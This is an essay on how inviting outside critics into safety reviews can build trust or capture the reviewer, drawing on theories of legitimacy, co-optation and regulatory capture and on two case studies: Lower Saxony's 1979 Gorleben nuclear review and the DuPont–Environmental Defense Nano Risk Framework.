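# Inviting outside critics into an organisation's safety reviews: how it builds trust and how it captures the critic

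## How outside review earns trust and how reviewers are captured

In an outside safety review, a person or organisation from outside an institution examines whether a technology the institution runs is safe. The institution is the host and the outsider is the assessor. The host usually invites the assessor, and sometimes it invites an organisation that has campaigned against it. Chemical manufacturers, suppliers of police equipment, AI companies and governments planning nuclear plants have all invited such reviews. In other cases a law or public authority puts the assessor in place, as with pollution auditors in factories and government examiners in banks.

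An outside review can give the public an otherwise missing check on the host. It can also give the host credibility it has not earned, and leave the assessor dependent on the host for access, money or standing. Sociologists, economists and legal scholars developed most of the theory of both effects by studying government agencies, and their terms apply to invited assessors with some adjustment.

### What an outside assessor adds

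A host that wants to open a plant or sell a product benefits when the public believes the plant or product is safe, whether or not it is. Most hosts will therefore say their technology is safe in either case, and a listener who knows this learns little from the claim. Even honest assurances can be unreliable, because engineers tend to test a system against the hazards they had in mind when they designed it, so they will probably overlook the same hazards in testing that they overlooked in the design. The same weakness affects risk reports, in which frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) argue how much risk their own models pose and why.

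Unlike the public, an assessor with the right training can follow the host's calculations and find mistakes in them. It also brings its own assumptions. For example, a critic reviewing a reactor may ask about sabotage where the host's engineers considered only equipment failure. An assessor also depends on public trust, and it will lose some of that trust if it clears a system that later fails. This gives it a reason to be careful that the host's press office does not have.

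Reputation only keeps an assessor careful, though, if failures come to light while people still remember who cleared the system. Rare accidents and the effects of slow poisons may take decades to appear. The people whose opinion matters to the assessor must also value accuracy. When hosts choose and pay their assessors, a reputation for leniency may bring in more work than one for rigour.

### Legitimacy

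The host of a review hopes to gain legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a synthesis of earlier research on organisations, gives the standard definition: a generalised perception that what an entity does is desirable, proper or appropriate within some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs. It separates three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on people understanding the organisation and taking it for granted. Neighbours of a chemical works might accept it for the jobs, because they think the firm behaves responsibly, or because it has always been there and nobody thinks to question it. A safety review bears mostly on moral legitimacy.

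Since the definition depends on perception, an institution can have legitimacy that it does not deserve. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) distinguishes two conceptions of legitimacy in the management literature. On one, an action is legitimate when stakeholders perceive it as meeting their norms, and on the other, when it actually meets them. The difference can be serious with a dangerous technology, because the public may trust an unsafe plant or refuse a safe one.

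Corporate lawyers understood the value of perceived legitimacy early. In 1892 Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean more and more to the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reprint the letter and observe that an industry can always answer its critics by pointing out that it has a regulator. They also warn against how scholars have used the letter. Olney was an interested party making a prediction, so his letter is not evidence that the commission came to favour the railroads.

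### Co-optation

*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick, is the classic study of what happens when an institution takes in outsiders. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, built dams and promoted development in a region where many local interests distrusted it. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, an organisation that is short of legitimacy gives outsiders visible positions and some responsibility but keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it yields to people who already have power and lets them shape policy, but does not admit this publicly.

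The TVA's farm programme was a case of the informal kind. The agency worked through the region's agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the better-off farmers' main lobby. It gained local support, and in exchange the colleges and their allies pulled its agricultural and land policies towards their own preferences. *Missing in Action* (2015), an essay on Selznick's legacy, describes his lasting concern as how interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, puts more weight on open conflict, including the politics of the New Deal and "ruthless domination".

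In discussions of outside review, co-optation usually has the narrower meaning of a host absorbing its critics so that their opposition weakens while the host keeps control. This is close to Selznick's formal co-optation. Whether an invitation fits this description depends on whether the critic's seat carries any power over what the host does. The TVA case also shows that outsiders can influence the host, which is presumably what a critic hopes to do by accepting an invitation.

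### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

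Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it has become the standard citation for the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses and cites its famous sentence.

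Carpenter and Moss object mainly to how Stigler inferred capture. He told researchers to deduce the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking at who gains. But every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly, as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They think anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry worked for the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Few allegations meet this standard. Even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished US airline regulator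 that they consider perhaps the nearest to a proven example, falls short on the industry's intent and action. The public interest is also hard to define, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests statutes that have survived court challenges as one possible measure.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. Corrosive capture occurs when firms make rules or enforcement milder, whereas Stigler worried about firms using rules to keep out competitors. An assessor can't keep out the host's competitors, so its capture will nearly always be corrosive. For example, it may ask narrower questions, soften its findings, or move a problem from the summary to an appendix.

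For an assessor, capture means a lasting shift of its judgement or conduct towards the host's interests. This definition drops Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, because a softened report misinforms its readers whether or not anyone at the host planned the softening. Dropping intent makes capture easier to allege, so the rest of their test matters more. One mild report is weak evidence of capture, since a critic who sees the host's data for the first time may find that some of its own fears were exaggerated, and to an outsider this honest change of mind looks much like capture.

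### Cultural capture

The familiar routes to capture are material, such as bribes, budgets and the hope of a better-paid job in the industry. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) adds "cultural capture", which needs no material incentive and works through shared but unstated understandings of the world. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle.

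Kwak supports each mechanism with experiments. When researchers sort people into groups at random or by some trivial attribute, the members give more money to their own group. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In a bargaining experiment, players offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague could watch them from behind, but only if the two often shared shifts. None of these people were regulators, so applying the results to bank supervisors is an analogy. Kwak also gives an anecdote about a regulator. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. When an executive mistook a bank regulator's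 employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak's closest example to the invited critic is Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger whom the US Treasury invited to meet officials in 2009. Waldman wrote that he came away flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to the officials, and so had been "corrupted, a little". The only material benefit on offer was cookies, according to Kwak, who attended a similar briefing.

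Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because people who adopt a host's view can always cite reasons for it, often decent ones. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes this, noting that regulatory decisions have too many causes and that data on social ties, such as whose children go to school together, are scarce. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard of evidence as any other kind, so they do not count a drift in opinion that firms did not deliberately bring about. Kwak replies that if rules guard only against bribery and similar practices, a sophisticated interest group will use other channels of influence.

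Group loyalty can also bias a reviewer against the host. Kwak notes that people who join an environmental regulator probably hold strong views about protecting the environment and expect themselves to act on them. An assessor from a campaigning organisation has an in-group of colleagues and donors who may see a favourable finding as a betrayal.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An assessor is independent in fact if its relationship with the host does not bias its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the arrangement would see no reason for suspicion. An assessor can have either without the other. Waldman took no money and would have passed any ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, yet by his own account the meeting moved him. A consultant on a large fee from the host may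 write a blunt and accurate report that nobody believes.

The public can see only whether a reviewer appears independent, so rules on independence mostly cover things that leave a record, such as fees, shareholdings and job moves. These are imperfect proxies for actual independence, which makes a report accurate. An organisation seeking legitimacy needs only a reviewer who appears independent, because that is enough to get the report believed.

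### What a report is worth: an example with numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us put rough values on this. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

Take 1,000 systems, of which 200 are unsafe, so that the prior chance of danger is 20%. An honest assessor flags 80% of the unsafe systems and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. It therefore writes 240 critical reports, 160 on unsafe systems and 80 on safe ones. The other 760 reports are favourable, and 40 of those concern unsafe systems. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

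P(unsafe | favourable) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%

If capture turns half of all critical findings into favourable ones, the number of favourable reports grows to 880, of which 120 concern unsafe systems. A favourable report then lowers the chance of danger only to about 14%, but a reader who does not know about the capture will still put it at 5%. The gap between those two figures is credibility that the host has not earned. Because 14% is still lower than 20%, this is weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, where the review has lost much of its value but not all of it.

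Suppose instead that the assessor stays honest and the host blocks every critical report. If readers know that a review took place and that the host blocks only bad news, they can infer that a missing report was critical. Of the 240 missing reports, 160 are on unsafe systems, so the chance of danger rises to about 67%, exactly as if the host had published the criticism. But suppose the reviews are secret and hosts commission them for one system in ten. Readers then can't tell the 24 systems with blocked reports from the 900 that nobody reviewed, and the absence of a report raises their estimate of danger only from 20% to 21%.

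| What the reader sees | Unsafe systems | All systems in this position | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Favourable report, honest assessor | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Favourable report, half of critical findings reversed | 120 | 880 | 14% |
| Silence after a review known to the public | 160 | 240 | 67% |
| Silence, with secret reviews of one system in ten | 196 | 924 | 21% |

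Secrecy can also make a favourable report weaker evidence of safety. If a host secretly hires three honest assessors, whose errors are independent, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any, the true chance of danger after publication is still about 11%. A missing report is also harder to interpret in practice than in this example, because reports run late or get stuck in disputes over trade secrets.

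### Seven questions for comparing cases

The theory and the arithmetic lead to the same seven questions about reviews of a nuclear plan and of an AI model, although these reviews have little in common technically.

1. Who chose the assessor, and was it already a critic? A host that chooses can pick someone lenient. Approval from a known critic is worth more than approval from a neutral party, and its criticism is worth less. If a critic flags 95% of unsafe systems but also 40% of safe ones, its approval lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 2%, while its disapproval raises the chance only to 37%.

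2. Who set the scope? An honest assessor can produce a reassuring report if the host confines it to the questions with reassuring answers.

3. What could the assessor see? Documents that the host selected are a poor substitute for raw data, free access to staff and the chance to run tests. The fullest access goes to an embedded evaluator, an assessor who works inside a developer much as an employee does. Such an evaluator should catch more, and also spends every day among the people whose work is under review, which is where Kwak would expect cultural capture.

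4. Who paid? Money from the host damages independence in appearance at once, and may damage it in fact if the assessor needs the next contract. Unpaid assessors can depend on the host too, for access or prestige.

5. Who controlled publication? A veto right lets the host stop a report altogether. A redaction right lets it remove information from a report that still appears, and here much depends on who decides what counts as confidential and whether readers can see that something is missing.

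6. Did the host have to respond? If it can ignore the findings without explanation, the critic has a seat and no influence, as in formal co-optation. A duty to answer in public falls short of a duty to obey, but it leaves a record for others to judge.

7. Who could end the arrangement, and would anyone hear of it? An assessor that the host can dismiss at will has a reason to stay agreeable. An assessor that can resign publicly has some leverage in return. Some arrangements give the host a silent exit, the option of leaving an assessment without its participation or withdrawal becoming public, which has come up in the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A silent exit puts readers in the last row of the table, where silence is compatible with almost anything.

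## Lower Saxony invites nuclear critics to review the Gorleben plan, 1978–79

In March 1979, twenty scientists from several countries, known as critics of nuclear power, delivered a review of a nuclear fuel centre that West German electricity companies wanted to build near the village of Gorleben. The state government of Lower Saxony, where Gorleben lies, had commissioned and paid for the review. The government did not own or run the project, but it could refuse it a licence.

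### The plan and the people behind it

Gordon Thompson led the review's group on hazards. His *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing* (2003) describes a centre that would have combined a reprocessing plant with pools for spent fuel, a plutonium store and fuel factory, a works for turning liquid waste into glass, and an underground repository in a salt dome. The reprocessing plant would have chemically extracted the uranium and plutonium left in spent reactor fuel for use in new fuel.

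The federal government also wanted the centre, because it had made permission to build and run reactors depend on proof that their operators could deal with the waste. In November 1976 three federal ministers came to Hanover, the state capital, and asked Ernst Albrecht, the Christian Democratic premier, to name a site without delay. His government chose Gorleben on 22 February 1977. DWK, the utilities' reprocessing company, applied for a licence five weeks later, and a federal institute applied in July to build the repository.

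Albrecht seems to have expected little trouble. Andreas Graf von Bernstorff, a forest owner and a member of Albrecht's own party, held about half of the land. He later told a parliamentary inquiry that, at their first meeting, Albrecht had said the matter would be over in two years and people would get used to the plant, as they had elsewhere (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 64. Sitzung des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses*, 2012). In 1978 Bernstorff turned down a large offer for his land, although DWK's chairman had warned him that the state might expropriate him for a fraction of the price.

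### Commissioning the critics

When the state government named the site, it promised to determine, before any licensing, whether an integrated centre of this kind was feasible in principle on safety grounds. Danzmann's *The Challenge of Public Hearings as Experienced in the FRG* explains that German law already provided for a public hearing on every nuclear plant, but that hearing was part of the licensing procedure and began from the applicant's completed documents. Albrecht's inquiry was an extra step his government chose to take.

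*The Story of the Gorleben International Review*, a short account that accompanied one chapter of the critics' report, says the government was responding to public unease. In an interview, Gorleben Archiv's *Für kein Geld der Welt* (2017), Bernstorff said he likes to think that he and his allies brought about the hearing by demanding it from Albrecht. The government also consulted the official commissions on reactor safety and radiation protection, but their approval would probably have done little to calm people who already distrusted official experts and would give more weight to approval from known critics.

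The scientists worked in subgroups and had a secretariat. Thompson considers the time and money they received essential to the quality of their findings. Neither he nor *The Story* records who drew up the list of names, how large the fees were, or which of DWK's documents the group could see. These gaps make it hard to judge how independent the group was.

Deutsches Atomforum, the nuclear industry's association, published a German record of the hearing as *Rede – Gegenrede* (roughly "speech and reply") in 1979, with the state government's permission and support from the federal research ministry. The critics' arguments therefore reached German readers through a publisher that had reason to disagree with them.

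### Six days in Hanover

The physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker chaired the hearing, which lasted six days between 28 March and 3 April 1979. Five critical German scientists joined the twenty reviewers, and about 35 scientists spoke for the project. Thompson calls the hearing public, while *The Story* calls it "semi-public". No lawyers took part. Albrecht and several members of his cabinet attended throughout, so the people who would decide on the plan heard each side answer the other directly rather than through officials' summaries.

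Six weeks later, Albrecht went through the main disputes in a statement to the state parliament. Deutsches Atomforum reprinted the statement with the record. It is a politician's account, so it is better evidence of what he accepted than of how well each side argued.

One dispute concerned the radioactivity the plant would release in normal operation. The law allowed a neighbour to receive up to 30 millirem a year through the air and as much again through water, but Albrecht said he would hold the operator to a maximum of 10. Natural radiation in West Germany came to about 110 millirem a year. About 25 in every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year. If everyone near the plant received the full 10 millirem, that rate would rise to 25.01 by a United Nations committee's method, or to 25.06 by the critics' highest estimates. The estimates differed by a factor of six, but the increase was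 only one or six extra deaths a year per million people. Albrecht considered either figure small compared with the other risks of life.

Albrecht took the stores much more seriously. They would hold over 95% of the plant's radioactive material, and DWK's design relied on machinery and operators to keep the spent fuel cool. He dismissed the "horror scenarios" in which the whole inventory escapes into the air, but he refused to license the design as it stood. He demanded a fuel store whose cooling would not depend on equipment or human reliability, and he ruled out keeping highly radioactive waste in liquid form during normal operation, because liquid disperses easily.

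Gorleben lay close to the border with East Germany, and according to Thompson the risk of war was a major factor in the decision. Albrecht said he would shut the plant down if war broke out, but he also wanted a plan for moving dispersible material underground. He believed that guards and thick walls could keep terrorists away from the plutonium, but conceded that nothing could fully rule out theft by an employee. He said it was up to the federal government to decide whether to accept that risk.

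The critics made less headway on the salt dome. Albrecht told parliament that the salt domes of northern Germany had survived for more than 100 million years with their cores intact, and that a suitable one would pose no risk to people now alive. He accepted that only drilling and mining could show whether the Gorleben dome was suitable. Geologists continued to argue about its suitability. In September 1979 the University of Hanover's geological institute published *Probleme und Risiken bei der geplanten Einlagerung radioaktiver Abfälle* (Mauthe 1979), on the problems and risks of putting radioactive waste into a salt dome in the region.

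The last dispute was over whether West Germany needed reprocessing at all. Albrecht said the hearing had newly established that spent fuel could safely stay in storage for several decades. Reprocessing would be fully worthwhile only with fast breeder reactors, which could get about sixty times as much energy from the same fuel, and the country had not yet tested its first large breeder. A decision on reprocessing could therefore wait.

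### "Technically feasible, politically unenforceable"

On 16 May 1979 Albrecht recommended that the federal government stop pursuing the reprocessing plant. He told parliament that a centre could in principle be built safely, but that this left open whether it was indispensable and whether it was politically achievable. He added that everyone in the chamber knew the real problem lay there. Germans remember him saying that the centre was technically feasible but could not be pushed through politically. Bernstorff quotes that sentence in the interview, but it does not appear in the printed statement.

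The famous version makes his technical judgement sound more favourable than it was. He had found that a centre could be safe if DWK made "essential" changes, but he had rejected the one DWK proposed. *The Story* therefore treats the outcome as a refusal because of the design, with no prospect of a new application unless the design changed.

Fear of demonstrators was only part of Albrecht's political argument. He also said that building the plant would be legal, but wrong until large parts of the population were convinced that it was necessary and acceptably safe. He gave special weight to the views of people who lived nearby because this dispute was about how people judged a risk to their own health, whereas most planning disputes are between competing interests. Regional branches of the Social Democrats and Free Democrats, who governed together in Bonn, had come out against reprocessing,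 and Albrecht made the partisan point that nobody could expect the public to trust a plant while the responsible politicians were quarrelling over it.

The critics had not converted him to their general outlook either. In the same speech he described the anti-nuclear movement as a protest against the risks of life in general, rooted in the fear of death, and reminded parliament that coal mining still killed about 100 people a year.

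### Did the review matter?

Thompson thinks the hearing worked well enough to serve as a model. In a 2003 memo, he recommended the format to Americans who were arguing about attacks on nuclear sites. He singled out its use of paid, independent scientists, the absence of lawyers and public-relations staff, and the debate in front of the decision-makers. As a paid participant, he has an interest in the review's reputation. But his account fits the actions of the premier, Albrecht, who quoted the critics' cancer estimate in parliament and required changes to the fuel stores that would have cost the owner a great deal.

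It probably helped that the state commissioned the review, rather than DWK, which owned the project. A review commissioned by DWK would have reported to the company that had designed the pools and would have had to pay for new ones. The state had much less to lose by accepting a damaging finding. The scientists also had no permanent seat to protect, because they had been hired for one report and one hearing.

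Still, the state was not a neutral judge, because it had chosen the site and Albrecht believed that the country needed nuclear power. He kept one part of the plan, the exploration of the salt dome at that site.

Public opposition may explain the decision more simply, with the review playing little part. On 28 March, the day the hearing opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania partly melted down. At the same time, farmers from the Gorleben area were driving a convoy of tractors to Hanover to protest. Seven weeks later Albrecht gave up the reprocessing plant, citing public opinion as the obstacle. He said that since the Harrisburg accident, politicians of every camp had adopted the principle that safety comes first. The critics' findings also did not end West German interest in reprocessing. The industry began building a plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria in 1985,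 met large protests there too, and abandoned it in 1989.

Albrecht's statement to parliament fits poorly with the view that the review gave him a respectable justification for a retreat he had to make anyway. If he had wanted such a justification, he could have cited the critics' accident scenarios and declared the plant too dangerous. Instead he said that it could be made safe, which made him look as if he had yielded to pressure.

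The evidence better supports different causes for different parts of his decision. Protest and the Three Mile Island accident most likely explain why he dropped the reprocessing plant. The review and the hearing help to explain his alternative, which was to store the fuel for decades in a form that needs no active cooling and decide about reprocessing later. Thompson reports that Germany went on to adopt dry storage in thick-walled casks, inside buildings designed to resist anti-tank missiles. Germany might have done so without the review, whose effect can't be separated from the accident's. Bernstorff credits the hearing, the farmers' convoy and the accident together, and the historian Tiggemann also pairs the hearing with the accident in *The Elephant in the Room*, an account of how the site was chosen. The causes were also connected from the start, because public unease had led the government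 to commission the review.

### What happened at Gorleben afterwards

The drilling that Albrecht had announced soon revived the conflict. In May 1980 protesters occupied a drilling site in a burnt stretch of forest and built a village there, the "Free Republic of Wendland". *The Anti-Nuclear "Free Republic of Wendland"* (Frey, 1980) described the village while it stood. Thousands of police cleared the village on 4 June. By 1982, according to Tiggemann, independent geologists were in open dispute with the federal geological institute over the salt dome. In July 1983 the federal government decided to explore underground only at Gorleben.

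A storage hall for spent fuel was also built, and casks of highly radioactive waste began to arrive in 1995, according to a leaflet by the activist network Nuclear Heritage (2011). Bernstorff told the inquiry that a contract gave the local municipality a large yearly payment, which rose with the number of casks, as long as it supported the store by every means it had. Opponents called this the "good behaviour contract".

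Later disclosures did more harm to the state's credibility. In 2009 the environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, published a telex as evidence that Helmut Kohl's government had doctored an official report on the site's suitability (Physics Today, *Germany's nuclear waste becomes an election issue*, 2009). Gabriel's party was trailing badly in an election campaign, so he had a motive to exploit it. Bernstorff testified that the removed passages included a warning that the clay above the dome was too thin to hold back contamination permanently. In 2016 a federal commission on nuclear waste could not agree on a history of the Gorleben mine, and the copy of its report in the Deutscher Bundestag's archive has two versions side by side.

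In 1979, being commissioned by Lower Saxony gave the reviewers some distance from the industry. By 2010, the state's involvement in a study had itself become grounds for suspicion. When Tiggemann concluded that year that the choice of Gorleben had been legitimate and in line with normal practice, Greenpeace's *Studie zu Endlagerstandort Gorleben einseitig beschönigend und manipulativ* (2010) asked whether the state's environment ministry had guided what he wrote.

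Bernstorff told the inquiry in 2011 that secrecy and insincerity had completely destroyed trust over nuclear waste. But he did not hold the hearing against the state. In the 2017 interview he recalled that period as the most heated of the conflict, and as a time when he felt people could achieve something. The federal search for a repository dropped the Gorleben salt dome in 2020. *Das große Nebelwerfen* (2020), an issue of the anti-nuclear magazine .ausgestrahlt, celebrated a victory after 43 years of resistance, and its cover story accused the officials running the new search of laying a smokescreen.

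## DuPont and Environmental Defense write a nanomaterial safety framework, 2005–07

Between 2005 and 2007, the chemical company DuPont and Environmental Defense, an American environmental group now called Environmental Defense Fund, wrote the Nano Risk Framework, a procedure that companies can use to assess the risks of their own nanomaterials. Environmental Defense was a co-author, unlike the Gorleben reviewers, who judged a project that other people had designed.

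Nanomaterials contain particles about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Substances can behave differently at this size, which makes some useful in sensors and textiles but could also make them harmful in unfamiliar ways. Chemical regulations identified substances by name, regardless of particle size. Governments wanted firmer proof that this was inadequate before changing the rules, according to Krabbenborg's *Deliberation on the risks of nanoscale materials* (2020), a study of the partnership that draws on interviews with both sides.

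### Why the two worked together

In June 2005 DuPont's chief executive, Chad Holliday, and Environmental Defense's president, Fred Krupp, published a joint column in the Wall Street Journal. They cited chlorofluorocarbons, which industry adopted as non-toxic refrigerants after 1928 but which turned out decades later to destroy the ozone layer. They wanted the US government to spend about 10% of its nanotechnology budget studying risks, up from 4%. They also suggested that a collaboration could set interim standards around the world while governments worked on regulations. SourceWatch's *Environmental Defense Dances With DuPont On Nanotechnology*, a hostile wiki article, argues that interim standards would let DuPont go ahead with its products before any regulation arrived.

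Environmental Defense had made the first approach, in 2004 by Krabbenborg's account. It was interested in using nanotechnology for clean energy and pollution control, but grew worried about the hazards as it learned more. Foresight Institute's *Corporate standards of care needed for nanotech* quotes the group as arguing in the summer of 2005 that federal agencies were unlikely to act in time for the materials then reaching the market, so industry would have to set standards for the near term.

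DuPont hesitated because it was already discussing nanotechnology with other organisations, and its staff doubted that an environmental group would know the science. But the company also remembered the public's rejection of genetically modified crops, which Linda Fisher, its chief sustainability officer, blamed partly on too little contact between industry and campaign groups. Her argument was about getting a technology accepted, while Environmental Defense's was about making it safe. A good framework could achieve both, but a weak one might still win acceptance if it carried an environmental group's name.

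### Labs, a cottage and separate bills

The partnership began in September 2005. The two organisations signed a non-disclosure agreement, and DuPont let Environmental Defense into its laboratories so that the work could start from real production processes. Joint groups worked on ecology, workplace safety and human health. Each side brought its own model of the framework, and they argued until they agreed on a common one. When they announced the partnership that October, they did not publish their agreement or a summary of its main terms, according to SourceWatch.

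Environmental Defense paid its own expenses so that nobody could accuse DuPont of co-opting it. Some outside money supported its work on setting up the partnership, and Krupp said this came from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Pew Charitable Trusts ran with the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington. The partners later launched the framework at the Wilson Center, where the project's science adviser, Andrew Maynard, praised it. Maynard was a specialist in the field, but his project had helped pay for setting up the partnership.

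Environmental Defense paid its own way, so it did not depend on DuPont for money. It could still have been influenced by friendship and status, as Kwak describes, and the teams occasionally went to a cottage that DuPont owned to "work and play together" and build trust. But the clearest change of mind that Krabbenborg found was at DuPont, where one team member had expected the environmentalists to be more political than scientific and soon decided he had been wrong.

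### What the framework asked of a company

The final version runs to about 100 pages, including a 14-page worksheet. Goode (2007), in *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework*, sets out its six steps:

1. Describe the material and its intended uses.
2. Profile its properties, its hazards and people's exposure to it, from manufacture to disposal.
3. Evaluate the risks, and decide how to deal with gaps in the data.
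4. Assess the options for managing those risks, and recommend one.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, record the reasons, and share "appropriate" information inside and outside the company.
6. Review the decision at regular intervals, and whenever new information or a new use calls for it.

Little was known about these materials, so the third step allowed a company without data to use findings from a similar material or assume a "reasonable worst case". If nobody had tested whether a powder damaged the lungs, for example, the company would treat it as harmful and protect its workers until tests showed otherwise. This gave the company a reason to pay for tests, because good results could spare it the cost of the precautions. The framework also called for more data as a material moved from the laboratory towards sale.

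A company using the framework decided for itself which worst case was reasonable, which risks were acceptable and what information was appropriate to share. Environmental Defense had helped write the framework but would not check how other companies applied it. A company could therefore cite a framework with Environmental Defense's name on it for a material the group had never examined.

DuPont tried the framework on three materials: a titanium dioxide that shields plastics from the sun, carbon nanotubes in plastic composites, and tiny particles of metallic iron for cleaning polluted sites. The iron is the most informative case. Fisher said at the launch that the assessment had shown DuPont how much it did not know about parts of the project, and that the company had postponed a pilot test until it knew more (Technology Law Source, *DuPont and Environmental Defense Launch Nano Risk Framework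 at Woodrow Wilson Center*, 2007). Krabbenborg adds that the doubts concerned environmental risks. These matter a good deal because users would release the iron into the environment on purpose.

So the procedure could lead to a decision to wait, at least at DuPont. That decision probably cost the company little, since it delayed a test and did not withdraw a product from sale. DuPont was also both the subject and the judge of the assessment.

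### The open letter

The partners first sent drafts in confidence to selected companies, civil society groups, unions and regulators. In February 2007 they put a draft online and asked for comments by March 30 (Semiconductor Digest, *March 30 deadline for commentary on DuPont Nano Risk Framework*, 2007).

On 12 April twenty organisations rejected the draft outright in *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (Civil Society-Labor Coalition, 2007). The signatories included the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the United Steelworkers, an international union of food workers, Greenpeace, three branches of Friends of the Earth, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Third World Network.

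They argued that industries had often used voluntary rules to delay or weaken binding ones, and objected to industry "and its allies" usurping the public's role in government oversight. They had declined to comment on the draft because they believed even sceptical comments would help legitimise it as a "starting point or ending point" for policy. They wrote that the proposal was at best a public relations campaign, and at worst could set a precedent for officials to hand policy decisions to industry.

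The signatories objected to who had written the framework and what governments might do with it, and criticised none of its six steps. Improving the method would therefore not have satisfied them. In *Nanotech Critics Warn Against Industry Self-Regulation* (Chen 2007), Erich Pica of Friends of the Earth said the issue was much bigger than a voluntary framework negotiated between one environmental group and one company.

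Lawyers who worked with industry were unimpressed by the coalition's objections. Technology Law Source's *Environmental Defense Not Green Enough According to New Coalition* (2007) praised the draft as inclusive. Mark Mansour, a Washington lawyer whom Gale interviewed for *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*, said it was unreasonable to exclude the people who knew most about nanotechnology, and that federal agencies lacked the money to do what the coalition wanted. These are fair points about who should contribute to a standard, but they don't explain why one company and one group should write it.

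A former employee of the chemical company Evonik shared the coalition's fear about comments. He told Krabbenborg that some of his colleagues would have liked to join the deliberations but were not invited, and he felt that commenting on the finished document was more a way of legitimising it than a real chance to shape it. He still thought DuPont and Environmental Defense deserved great credit, because nobody had produced such detailed instructions in the 30 years since the main American law on toxic chemicals was passed.

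### The partners' answer and the final version

The partners launched the final version on 21 June, ten weeks after the letter. In Technology Law Source's account, neither replied to the coalition by name, but both addressed the charge that they were getting in the way of regulation. Gwen Ruta of Environmental Defense called the framework a "stepping stone" and a challenge to federal agencies to make progress on rules and fund more research. Fisher said DuPont did not intend it as a substitute for regulation, and hoped the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would consider it when writing rules. The framework also includes a disclaimer that it is not meant to replace regulation or public discussion.

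Scott Walsh, who led the project for Environmental Defense, told Goode that the partners had added about 15 pages in response to outside input. That suggests they took some of the comments seriously, but the additions did not address the coalition's main objections, because the framework was still voluntary and still had two authors. Some commenters had also asked the partners to cover social equity, privacy and economic development. The partners agreed that these mattered but left them to others, saying that their expertise lay in health, safety and the environment.

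### What co-authorship did to the critic

Environmental Defense helped write the framework from the inside, which gave it influence that outside commenters did not have. Its vice-president told Krabbenborg that the two sides had debated every point of the framework. DuPont then made the procedure mandatory for its own nanomaterials. Environmental Defense therefore had more power than outsiders have under what Selznick called formal co-optation, where they get a visible role but no power.

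The influence did not extend beyond the project, however. The same vice-president said that the group could not suddenly start objecting to how DuPont tested particular chemicals, or to the rest of its chemicals policy, because that would have been "a whole different project". Joint projects normally have an agreed scope, but this one kept most of DuPont's conduct off the agenda for the nearly two years that the watchdog spent inside the company.

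Publishing the framework gave Environmental Defense a further stake in it, because a co-author who finds a flaw must admit to its own mistake, while an outside assessor can gain credit for the discovery. By July 2008 the group was promoting the framework, and its joint press release with DuPont announced translations into three languages and listed the companies and officials who had welcomed it (Environmental Defense Fund, 2008). Co-authorship can thus draw a critic towards the host's side without any payment, because both reputations now depend on the same work.

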